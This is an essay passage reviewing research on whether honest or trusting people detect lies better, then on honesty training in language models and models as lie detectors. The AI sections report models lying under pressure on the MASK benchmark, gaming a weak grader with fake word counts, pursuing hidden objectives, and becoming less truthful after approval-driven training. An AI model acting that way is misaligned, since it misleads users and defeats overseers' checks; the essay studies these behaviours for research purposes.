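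Prisoners are a more demanding test because many of them have presumably told and heard more serious lies than most people. In Turi's study they were less accurate than the public, although repeat offenders did slightly better than other prisoners. Schindler (2020) reports two experiments that tried to replicate earlier findings that offenders are better at detecting lies. Offenders did worse than students in one and about the same as clinic staff in the other, with no significant difference overall. These results suggest that a lot of experience with deception is not enough to make someone a good judge of lies, but they don't rule out that practice helps, since offenders differ from students and clinic staff in many other ways.

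Another possibility is that both skills depend on the same knowledge. In the 2015 game, people took 5.5 seconds on average to start speaking when they lied and 4.1 seconds when they told the truth. The gap was smaller for speakers who were harder to catch. Wright and colleagues infer that judges treated hesitation as a sign of lying and that good liars controlled it. Someone who knows that a long pause looks suspicious can use that knowledge both to lie and to detect lies. This explanation would be stronger if the best judges were found to rely on pauses more than other judges did.

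General intelligence and empathy seem less likely to be the common factor. Neither correlated meaningfully with success at lying or detecting lies in the 2012 study, although only 31 of the players took the intelligence test. The link could also come from motivation rather than skill, since a player who badly wanted the £50 would presumably have tried harder both to lie convincingly and to catch the others lying.

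### An agent that could lie but doesn't

These explanations have different consequences for someone who knows how to lie but refuses to. If good liars detect lies well because they know what lies are like, then refusing to lie doesn't make an honest person worse at detecting them, because that person still has the knowledge. The honest detective from the first section would be in this position. Similarly, a scrupulously honest person who was willing to play along could have won both prizes in the game.

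If good liars detect lies better because they have practiced lying, honest people could be at a disadvantage, since they miss some of that practice. But the evidence that practice explains the link is limited, and it doesn't show that the practice has to involve really deceiving people. Acting, playing poker or studying exposed frauds might work just as well.

An agent that couldn't lie convincingly even if it tried is a different case. The 2012 and 2015 studies give some reason to expect it to be worse at detecting lies, but even the larger of their correlations leaves most of the variation in detection unexplained, so many poor liars would still be good at it.

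A better experiment would randomly assign people to practise lying, judging statements or an unrelated task for several weeks, and then test how well they detect strangers' lies. If those who practised lying improved and those who practised judging did not, that would be good reason to think honest people miss out on practice that helps detect lies.

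## Are honest and trusting people easier to fool?

The deception games in the previous section measured how well people lie when given a card with instructions to do so. Whether honest people are gullible depends more on how they behave and think without instructions. The relevant traits are how often a person lies, how far they trust other people, and how readily they believe a particular statement.

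Honesty, trust in people generally, and gullibility don't always go together. An auditor may never lie and still assume that half the companies she visits are hiding something. A con man may lie every day but think most people are decent, because he makes his living by exploiting their decency. Someone who thinks well of people may still not believe a stranger who says he left his wallet on a train.

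### The projection argument

The usual case for thinking that honest people are gullible relies on projection, the habit of using oneself as a guide to others. It has three premises:

1. People expect others to be about as honest as they are themselves.
2. People who expect honesty are more inclined to believe what they hear.
3. People who are more inclined to believe fall for more lies.

If all three are true, honest people will fall for more lies than dishonest people do.

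If two judges have the same sensitivity, the one who needs more suspicion before saying "lie" will miss more lies, as judge B did in the first section. Experiments on suspicion fit this pattern. According to Levine's *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he and Steve McCornack found in 1990 that warning people about possible lies made them less inclined to believe. Later work showed that suspicion makes people more accurate about lies and less accurate about truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. So a trusting person should miss more lies but accuse fewer honest people, unless trusting people are also better or worse at telling lies from truths.

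### Liars expect lies

There is good evidence that lying makes people trust others less. In *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke (2023) paired 416 strangers for text chats of up to 25 minutes about personal questions, such as "What is your most treasured memory?" One person in each pair always answered first. The researchers secretly told a randomly chosen group of these first speakers to lie throughout, and told everyone else to be honest. The liars rated their partners as less honest than the truthful first speakers rated theirs, although the partners in both groups reported lying very little.

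A card game described by Medical Xpress (2024) had a similar result. Players could lie about their cards to win more money. When they could win more, they lied more and became more suspicious of others, although other people lied no more often than before. The players' own lying statistically explained part of the rise in suspicion. The rest may have come from reasoning about incentives, since players have reason to expect more lies when more money is at stake.

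Outside experiments, people who frequently lie tend to believe that others do too. Researchers call this the deception consensus effect, and *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated* (Markowitz, 2024) describes the correlation as often strong. For example, online daters who lied a lot tended to think that other daters did as well, according to *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*. Some of them may have been right, since frequent liars may mix with other frequent liars.

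General trust is less closely related to lying. In a survey of 399 Americans, Sprigings and colleagues found that people who lied more in everyday life trusted others less, but the correlation was only −0.20. Lying frequency therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, and many honest people must be fairly distrustful.

Honest people aren't necessarily naive, even when they expect more honesty from others. Human Progress' *People overestimate the actual dishonesty of others* reports on 11 experiments in which more than 8,000 participants could lie anonymously for personal gain and guessed how many others would. On average, they guessed 13.6 percentage points too high. Someone whose own honesty led them to guess a little lower would probably be closer to the truth than a habitual liar.

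### Are trusting people gullible?

The psychologist Julian Rotter proposed in 1971 that people have a general expectation about whether they can rely on what others tell them. In 1980 he concluded that people who expect others to be reliable are not gullible.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that trust is a form of social intelligence. On his account, trusting people take more risks with strangers, so they are betrayed more often and learn what untrustworthy people are like. Distrustful people avoid these risks, so they are cheated less often but get less practice at telling good partners from bad ones. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already good at spotting cheats can trust strangers with less risk.

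In *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Carter and Weber tested whether trusting people are better at detecting lies. They first asked 46 business students which of two managers should interview job applicants at a company with a history of dishonest applications. The managers were equally capable, but one assumed that people were trustworthy and the other was suspicious by nature. Thirty-nine students (85%) chose the suspicious manager, and the most common reason they gave was that trusting people are gullible.

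The main experiment suggested that the students had chosen the wrong manager. Carter and Weber recorded business students in simulated interviews for a real job. Some had to answer truthfully, and others had to tell at least three substantial lies to make themselves look like better candidates. All of them could double their $20 payment by convincing the interviewer, whom they believed to be an expert in lie detection. Another 29 people, who had filled in a trust questionnaire several days earlier, watched eight of the interviews, four of which included lies, and judged whether each candidate had lied.

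People who agreed more strongly with statements such as "Most people are basically honest" made more accurate judgments (a correlation of 0.53). They recognised more of the liars (0.54) but not reliably more of the truth-tellers (0.12). Trust accounted for 24% of the variation in d′, which measures how well a judge distinguishes lies from truths. It had no significant relation to response bias, the general tendency to judge people as lying or truthful. The less trusting judges were just as confident about the liars and, if anything, more willing to hire them.

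Carter and Weber had predicted this pattern. If trusting people learn from being betrayed, they should get better at recognising liars in particular, because wrongly doubting an honest person hurts less and is easier to forget.

But the study was very small, with 29 people judging eight interviews. The 95% confidence interval for the main correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.75. Each judge's score was also a poor measure of skill, since someone who guessed every time would get six or more of the eight right about one time in seven. And with only four liars, the result could depend on one or two whose lies the trusting judges happened to detect.

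### The direct test

Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024) tested the claim again in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*. In a registered study, researchers record their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose the analysis that gives the most interesting answer. A conceptual replication tests the same idea without copying the original procedure exactly. They extended the original study by examining how often people lie as well as how much they trust others.

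FORRT's public atlas of replication attempts lists the replication of *Not Pollyannas* as failed. In that replication, neither trust nor how often people lied predicted their accuracy at detecting lies or their truth bias.

If trust doesn't predict accuracy, trusting people show no sign of the skill we would expect from Yamagishi's theory. If trust doesn't predict truth bias, the business students were wrong to think that a trusting manager would believe more of what applicants told her. Honest people were no more inclined than frequent liars to believe others, which counts against the projection argument, and they were no worse at telling lies from truths.

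This is the most direct test so far of whether honest people are easier to fool, because it compares how much people lie with both their accuracy and their readiness to believe. Wright and colleagues' finding, described in the previous section, points the same way, but it concerns whether people approve of lying rather than how often they lie. The test is limited because most people say they lie very little, so research of this kind largely compares fairly honest people with each other and with a few prolific liars. Levine and colleagues also expected the replication to fail. Registration guards against some of the ways that expectation could have influenced the result, but a failed replication by supporters of Yamagishi's theory would be more convincing.

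### Expecting lies without seeing them

*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at whether trusting people are more likely to believe what others tell them. Its three preregistered experiments, with 679 people in total, measured trust first and asked for judgments in a later questionnaire. In the first experiment, participants judged whether 37 claims were true, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". In the second, they saw the same claims in speech bubbles, as if earlier participants had written them, and judged whether each person was lying. In the third, they acted as jurors and judged ten witness statements about thefts and traffic offences. The researchers chose claims and statements that people found hard to judge either way, which left plenty of room for trust to affect the answers.

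Trusting people were no more likely than others to believe the statements in any of the experiments. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. Even at the upper end of the confidence intervals, someone who scored four points higher on the seven-point scale of willingness to trust would believe only about 3 to 5 percentage points more of the statements.

(Bertram and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One of these favors "no effect" by 1,235 to 1. Such figures can depend on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows for. In the first experiment they stayed above 1,000 to 1 even when the researchers allowed only for small effects. In the other two, the same restriction cut them to about 10 to 1 or less, and for one measure of trust in the second experiment the evidence favored neither side.)

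The experiments also suggest that the projection argument is wrong to assume that people who expect fewer lies believe more statements. Participants estimated what percentage of people would lie to them in any given interaction. Those who trusted others more gave lower estimates, with correlations between −0.49 and −0.58 in the first two experiments. But the estimates did not predict how many of the witnesses' statements participants believed.

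One possible reason is that people judge a particular claim by whether it sounds right, not by their general view of humanity. Another is that a single question may measure cynicism more than the expectations people use in practice. The average estimate was about 37% in the first two experiments and 41% in the third, which seems far too high given how rarely people report lying.

Bertram and colleagues cite the 2024 replication as evidence that trusting people have more truth bias. That reading conflicts with FORRT's record of the result, and it would also fit poorly with the team's own findings.

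Believing that the world is just and people generally get what they deserve might also make people complacent. An earlier study reported that people who believe this are worse at detecting lies. According to FORRT's *Catching the liar as a matter of justice*, Markowitz tested the claim again in 2026 with 176 undergraduates and 352 members of the public and found no relationship in either group.

### Does distrust help?

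A distrustful state of mind might improve lie detection, even though a distrustful personality doesn't seem to. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) tried to induce distrust by having people squint, since people associate narrowed eyes with suspicion. In a small pilot study, people who squinted at photographs of strangers trusted the strangers less than people who held their eyes wide open did.

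In the first experiment, 93 students squinted or widened their eyes while watching eight people, half of them lying, deny stealing $100. Students who widened their eyes rated the liars as more deceptive than the truth-tellers (4.22 against 3.27 on a seven-point scale), while those who squinted rated the truth-tellers as more deceptive (4.15 against 3.27). In a second experiment, with 54 students and silent videos, students who squinted again rated truth-tellers as more deceptive than liars (5.31 against 3.19). Those who widened their eyes, or were given no instructions about their eyes, rated the two groups about the same.

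Stel and colleagues think this happens because distrust makes people think more deliberately, and so rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they avoid eye contact. In the second experiment, students who mentioned more of these false cues also gave higher ratings of deception.

Levine objects that false cues can't explain the results. If eye contact has nothing to do with lying, someone who relies on it will perform at chance. The students would have been wrong this consistently only if they used a strongly misleading cue or judged a very unusual set of speakers. Levine adds that people in other experiments still do no worse than chance after researchers train them to look for the wrong cues.

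Stel and van Dijk reply in *Response* that most earlier studies did not induce distrust. They distinguish distrust, which is expecting someone's motives to be bad, from suspicion, which is being unsure about them. They also point out that one of the false cues is backwards, since many people think liars move their hands more when they tend to move them less. But only 28% of the students mentioned hand movements, and the effect of this cue is unlikely to be large enough to explain such a strong reversal. Stel and van Dijk accept that false cues explain only part of the reversal.

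If squinting made the students in the first experiment distrustful, they should have rated people as more deceptive overall, but their average rating was almost the same as that of the students with wide eyes (3.71 against 3.75). Unusual speakers can't be the whole explanation either, because both groups watched the same eight videos. The second experiment did find more distrust overall, but it had only about nine students for each combination of instruction and type of speaker. Until other researchers repeat these experiments, they are weak evidence that distrust reverses people's judgments. There is much better evidence that suspicion helps people catch more lies but also leads them to make more false accusations.

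### Where trust could still matter

Some of the null results were almost inevitable, because people differ so little in how well they detect lies. *Transcranial Current Stimulation of the Temporoparietal Junction Improves Lie Detection* cites a meta-analytic estimate that the standard deviation of judges' real accuracy is only 0.8 percentage points. On a test with eight videos, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 18 points. Even a trait that perfectly matched people's real skill would then correlate only about 0.05 with their scores. This is another reason to doubt Carter and Weber's correlation of 0.53, but it also means that we can learn little about trust or honesty in particular from a failure to find a correlation with accuracy.

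Longer tests help only a little. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people judged 18 or more videos each and were right 55.7% of the time. The researchers could reliably measure how easy each speaker was to read, but not how good each judge was.

The null results on readiness to believe are more informative, because people do differ in this. In Bertram and colleagues' first experiment, participants judged 19 of the 37 claims true on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The standard deviation would have been about 3 if everyone had been equally inclined to believe. Trust didn't explain which participants were more credulous.

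In nearly all this research, though, participants were asked to judge whether someone was lying, and according to truth-default theory that question is itself a trigger for suspicion. Without it, trusting people might be less likely than others to consider that they are hearing a lie. Levine notes that volunteers almost never suspect that a fellow participant is secretly working for the experimenter. In Sprigings and colleagues' text chats, only 10 of 209 partners said afterwards that they had thought the other person was lying at any point, although about half of them had been talking to someone who lied throughout. If almost nobody becomes suspicious, honest people can't be much less suspicious than others. A setting with more warning signs might reveal a difference.

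Participants also usually have to judge only what they are given. They can't ask a job candidate for a reference or call the previous employer, and trusting people might make such checks less often in real life. Trusting people might also take more risks based on what they believe. According to Bertram and colleagues, distrustful people tend to hold back resources and avoid depending on others. A distrustful investor might therefore lose less money to fraud than a trusting one, simply because he turns down honest fund managers as well as dishonest ones.

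## What honesty training changes in a language model

Researchers can run a controlled experiment on a language model by copying it, training one copy to be honest and giving both copies the same test. With people, they have to compare those who happen to be honest with those who aren't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

### How a model learns about lying

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers adjust these weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. The text includes many accounts of deception, in detective novels, court reports and warnings about phone scams. To predict what a fictional swindler will tell his victim, or what will give him away, a model has to learn something about how lies work. Pre-training doesn't reward honesty, because the model is scored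 on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

The developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, often starting with examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

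In a February 2026 article listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's researchers discuss Claude, its language model, as something like a character in an AI-generated story. On this view, the later training would mostly determine which character the model plays, and the model could still write the others, including liars.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) gives some evidence that a model can keep both honest and dishonest behavior. The researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that correlated with honesty and used them to steer its answers. They made it lie about the tallest mountain when it would otherwise have answered honestly, and answer honestly when the prompt told it to lie.

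### What developers reward

Several different methods are called honesty training. The simplest rewards factually correct answers, as judged by an answer key. This can stop a model from repeating popular misconceptions, but it mainly trains accuracy and can even work against honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. If a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

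Developers can instead reward consistency between what a model says and what it otherwise treats as true. For example, they might ask it to reassure investors about a failing company and train it to reply honestly. A model with false beliefs could still do well in this training, just as a doctor can be honest while recommending an outdated dosage. The choice of prompts matters, because if the model would have answered honestly anyway, there is no dishonesty for the training to correct.

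Training can also reward a model for admitting its faults, such as ignoring an instruction or cheating on a task. This doesn't necessarily discourage the faults, so a model may learn to admit cheating without cheating any less.

Developers also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution published in January 2026. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The constitution says Claude shouldn't tell even white lies. This standard applies to sincere assertions, so playing a villain or writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2026 version lists honesty and transparency among five values and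 treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

Training on such documents rewards replies that fit the whole character, so honesty must be weighed against other traits when they conflict. It may also help a model apply honesty to situations that the training examples didn't cover. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching models the content of their written principles improved how they generalized from later training.

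### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To tell whether honesty training has worked, developers need a test that a model can't pass just by having more knowledge. The best-known attempt is the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To check that the model has a stable belief, Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. Another language model classifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

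*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure to lie. In some examples, the model has already said something false and has to decide whether to stand by it. In others, it is asked to make up statistics or to continue a draft that already contains false claims.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers by asking whether it had lied, with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, so it admitted that many of its false statements were lies.

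MASK's official honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so an evasion counts as much as an honest answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 73%, but no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. That means Claude either dodged the question or had no stable belief to contradict in at least a quarter of the examples. A model that learned to dodge every awkward question would get a perfect score. Researchers who use MASK to evaluate honesty training should therefore check whether the training replaced lies with honest statements or with evasions.

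Ren and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing lies in older, smaller models, but neither came close to eliminating them. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's score by 12.2 percentage points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. Training the models' internal activity to look more like it does under an honest prompt raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

All these figures are for models that developers have since replaced several times. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, few newer models have published scores, so it's hard to say how much the rates have improved.

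### Training dishonest models to be honest

Anthropic ran the most direct test of honesty training in November 2025. Its researchers assembled 32 models that were dishonest in various ways and compared methods of getting them to tell the truth. The best single method was to fine-tune the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. The training examples were unrelated to the topics used in testing. According to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

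The researchers also asked the models to judge whether their own statements were truthful. This method had an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The best method, which used an honesty-trained model as the judge, reached 0.88. More sophisticated techniques, including several that read or alter the models' internal activity, did worse than plain questions and fine-tuning.

Models that lied could often still identify their lies when asked, which suggests that the lying hadn't overwritten what they knew. The rise from 0.82 to 0.88 is harder to interpret. Honesty training may have made the judge better at telling lies from truths, or it may only have made it report its judgments more honestly, since a dishonest model can also lie about whether it lied.

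*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, examines a further problem with experiments on deliberately dishonest models, which is that the models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of trained models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They therefore built 13 new models and used each model's written reasoning to check its hidden beliefs.

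Honesty training can also appear to work because it removes what the model was hiding. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li studied models that other researchers had trained to follow secret instructions. After being fine-tuned to report honestly on themselves, the models often stopped following those instructions. If training removes a model's secret, the model can truthfully deny having one without having become more honest about secrets.

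*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports that rewarding a model during training for passing a lie detector makes it honest only under some conditions.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried to train models to be honest about their own misconduct. After a model answers a request, the developers prompt it again to report whether the answer did what it should have. They reward this report, called a confession, only for its honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward the cheating earned. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

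A model that can fool the program grading its answers could presumably also fool the one grading its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that it usually has no reason to, because confessing is easier. Suppose a coding task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. But once the model has cheated, explaining how is easy, and the explanation is easy to check. If a false denial would also work half the time, an honest confession is the better option whenever the grader would accept it more than half the time.

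In one experiment, the researchers asked a model for texts whose sentences had a set number of words, and deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true count was. The grader became worse at noticing failures as training went on. The accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though they relied on the same weak grader.

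Gains were smaller in other tests. When the model had done nothing wrong, its reports were mostly fine before training. Training made it more likely to name actual misbehavior as a failure, where previously it might have reported only being unsure. This change could come from greater honesty or from a more thorough search for mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that poor confessions came more often from confusion than from intentional misconduct, which favors the second explanation.

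A comment on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that confession training may stop working as models improve. Checking a model's claim that its work is fine is as hard as checking the work itself. As long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, confession training can reveal faults that people would have missed. A model that predicted this well would have less reason to confess.

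### When user approval pulls the other way

Most assistants also learn from people's approval, and an answer can please people without being true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what this can do to a model's honesty. They placed two small Llama models in a simulated shop, where the assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices and wants a particular feature, such as 5G. The researchers controlled whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it didn't, or had no information. They then compared the models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

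| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to say the feature was present when it was as when it wasn't, so a customer could learn a lot from its recommendation. Afterwards the ratio was only about 1.4, which made a positive answer very weak evidence that the feature was there.

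If an assistant doesn't know whether a product has a feature, saying that it does is not quite a lie, because the assistant doesn't believe the opposite. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech like this, produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang and colleagues measure it by how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs, which they estimate from the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers. RLHF weakened the connection between claims and beliefs more than it changed the beliefs themselves.

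The experiment used a harsh version of RLHF, since the customer couldn't check the claims and the training rewarded satisfaction before the customer had tried the product. Companies that train commercial assistants also use other signals, and raters who can check an answer may penalize a false one. But the experiment shows that a model can become much less honest without becoming much more confused about the facts. The same pressure to satisfy users can also lead models to agree with them when they are mistaken.

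### Does reasoning make models more honest?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The extra time could make them more honest by letting them consider the consequences, or less honest by letting them make up excuses. Earlier research found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that language models were more likely to choose the honest option if they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning generally helped more. They gave several models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models had to answer immediately, they chose the honest option about 80% of the time, though less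 often as the potential loss grew.

The arguments in the reasoning don't seem to explain the whole effect. Yuan and colleagues showed another model the reasoning with the final decision cut off and asked it to predict the decision. It identified about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones. They describe the second figure as no better than chance.

The reasoning was more informative than that description suggests. The two figures correspond to a hit rate of 0.53 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03, which give a d′ of nearly 2 by the formulas in the first section. The predicting model distinguished deceptive from honest choices well but was strongly biased towards predicting "honest". When it predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time, in a sample split evenly between the two outcomes. So the reasoning often revealed a coming deception, although it gave no clear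 warning of about half of the deceptive choices.

Another explanation, from Yuan and colleagues, is that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording a dilemma, running the model again, or adding random noise to its internal activity all turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. Reasoning may have a similar effect by giving the model many chances to return to its usual answer. If so, reasoning helps only because these models are honest by default, and it might not help a model that deceives by default.

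The study also measured only which option a model recommended to someone else, and recommending honesty is easier than being honest. When Liang and colleagues had models reason before responding as assistants, the models produced more empty rhetoric and more palters (true but misleading statements). Choosing between an honest option and a deceptive one may make honesty more salient than a sales conversation does.

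### Propensity or ability?

Most of these results are easiest to explain as changes in how models tend to behave rather than in what they can do. Adding a sentence to the prompt made the Llama models lie less on MASK, and a prompt can't remove an ability from a model's weights. Models in the simulated shop changed what they said more than what they believed. Another experiment from 2025, which *AI Safety at the Frontier* also describes, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The model then admitted to hidden objectives in quite different tasks, which the original model had never done. It still pursued those objectives, so the training had changed only its willingness to talk about them.

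The effects of training on falsehoods don't always spread to other tasks, so it is surprising that so little training spread so far. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had a model guess the sex of bloggers from their writing and give its reasons. They trained some copies on its correct answers and others on its wrong ones. In most tests, the two groups behaved almost identically afterwards. The researchers also tried training on persuasive wrong answers for which the model's internal activity usually indicated the right one. Even this had only a weak effect on honesty elsewhere, and none on MASK.

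Training on an unpleasant personality had a broader effect. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to show narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism, then tested them on a separate deception task. The original models told deceptive lies at about 34% of the opportunities, and the fine-tuned ones at about 48%. One possible explanation is that boasting and callousness indicate what sort of character the model is playing, while wrong answers about bloggers don't. Honesty training may work the same way, so a few examples of admitting a mistake might do more for a model's honesty than a thousand correct answers about geography.

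Honesty training could still reduce a model's ability to lie. A model that is able to lie but doesn't gets the same score on MASK as one that is unable to. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask an honesty-trained model to lie as well as it can, for instance while playing a character, and check whether it succeeds.

Nearly all of this research also measures whether a model's own statements are honest, and very little measures how well the model judges other people's statements. The closest result is that models can often recognise their own lies. But a model can check its own statement about the poverty rate against what it already believes. If a stranger writes that he is a bank employee and needs a customer's password, the model has no belief to check this against, so it has to work out what the stranger knows and wants, and whether his story makes sense.

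## How well language models tell lies from truths

Researchers test language models as lie detectors in much the same way they test people. In most tests, the model judges statements that people wrote or spoke, but in some recent ones it judges statements generated by models.

### Early models believed almost everything

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), an early comparison, found that models were much more likely than people to judge a message true. The study collected nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and from chatbots of the time, including GPT-4. Across different prompts, people judged 59% to 64% of messages true, and the models 67% to 99%.

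The models' lowest figure came from a prompt that told them half of the messages were lies. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports that, with a neutral prompt, the models caught about 1% of the lies and wrongly called 0.25% of the truths lies. When told that half of the messages were lies, they caught 45% of the lies and wrongly called 22% of the truths lies. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.50 to 0.64, while c, the lean towards "true", fell from 2.56 to 0.45. So the prompt mostly lowered how much suspicion the models needed before they said "lie". The d′ of 0.50 is very uncertain, because the models said "lie" only a handful of times under the neutral prompt.

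GPT-4 also didn't suspect deception when nobody asked it to assess honesty. For an everyday assistant, this may matter more than its judgments when asked, because people who paste in an email and ask for a reply rarely ask whether the sender is lying.

### Reasoning models are less trusting

Barkett and colleagues had eight newer models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under each of three prompts, for 4,800 verdicts. In the neutral prompt, they asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In a "veracity" prompt, they warned that the text might be deceptive, and in the third they gave the true share of lies.

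The main comparison paired models from the same company, one of which was trained to reason step by step before answering. On average, the reasoning models labelled 59% of the reviews truthful, and the ordinary models labelled 71% truthful. The difference was reversed for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model, R1, labelled 79% truthful and whose ordinary model, V3, labelled 55% truthful.

Because half of the reviews were fake, each model's accuracy and truth bias together determine how many lies it caught and how many truths it doubted. They give the following values:

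| Model | Type | d′, neutral prompt | c, neutral prompt | d′, veracity prompt | c, veracity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 1.04 | 1.80 | 0.88 | 1.61 |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ordinary | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ordinary | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
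| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 0.36 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

Barkett and colleagues name OpenAI's o3 as the best of the reasoning models and criticise GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, for catching so few lies. With the neutral prompt, o3 classified 67% of the reviews correctly and GPT-4.1 only 54.5%. But GPT-4.1 labelled just 11 of the 200 reviews fake, and 10 of them were. It seems to have told the reviews apart about as well as o3 did, but with a much higher threshold for labelling a review fake. With the veracity prompt, o3 did better and had almost no bias. Averaged over all three prompts, though, the two models have nearly the same d′, 1.04 for o3 and 1.06 for GPT-4.1.

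With 100 lies and 100 truths, the margin of error on d′ is about ±0.4 for a typical model and about twice that for GPT-4.1 with the neutral prompt, where the estimate depends on a single false accusation. Across the three pairs, the average d′ was 0.77 for the reasoning models and 0.58 for the ordinary ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference in bias is clearer, at least for the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

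Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning interrupts a model's tendency to judge statements true. If so, it doesn't do this reliably. o4-mini, another reasoning model that OpenAI released at the same time as o3, caught only 7% of the fake reviews with the neutral prompt, 8% with the veracity prompt, and 32% when the prompt said that half of the reviews were fake.

They also apply the word "sycophantic" to models that classify nearly everything as truthful. This is doubtful because the person who wrote the review is not the user, so calling the review genuine flatters nobody in the conversation. A model could accept strangers' claims too readily without agreeing too readily with its user, or the reverse.

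### The same model can lean either way

Truth bias varies even within a single model. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the studies involved over 19,000 "AI participants", which were runs of the model with personas such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate. The personas made no meaningful difference.

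In one study, the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its high score on lies came mostly from a strong lean towards answering "lie" (c = −0.97), since its d′ was only about 0.21. The averages for people given earlier, 47% of lies and 61% of truths, work out to a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.18. So the model separated lies from truths about as well as people typically do, and differed from them mainly in calling most honest speakers liars.

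The bias depended on the kind of recording. When the model watched students being questioned about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. It may have treated the interrogation itself as evidence of guilt. When people talked about their friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements honest, and 57.7% of its judgments were correct. If half of those statements were lies, its d′ was about 0.46 and its c about +0.59.

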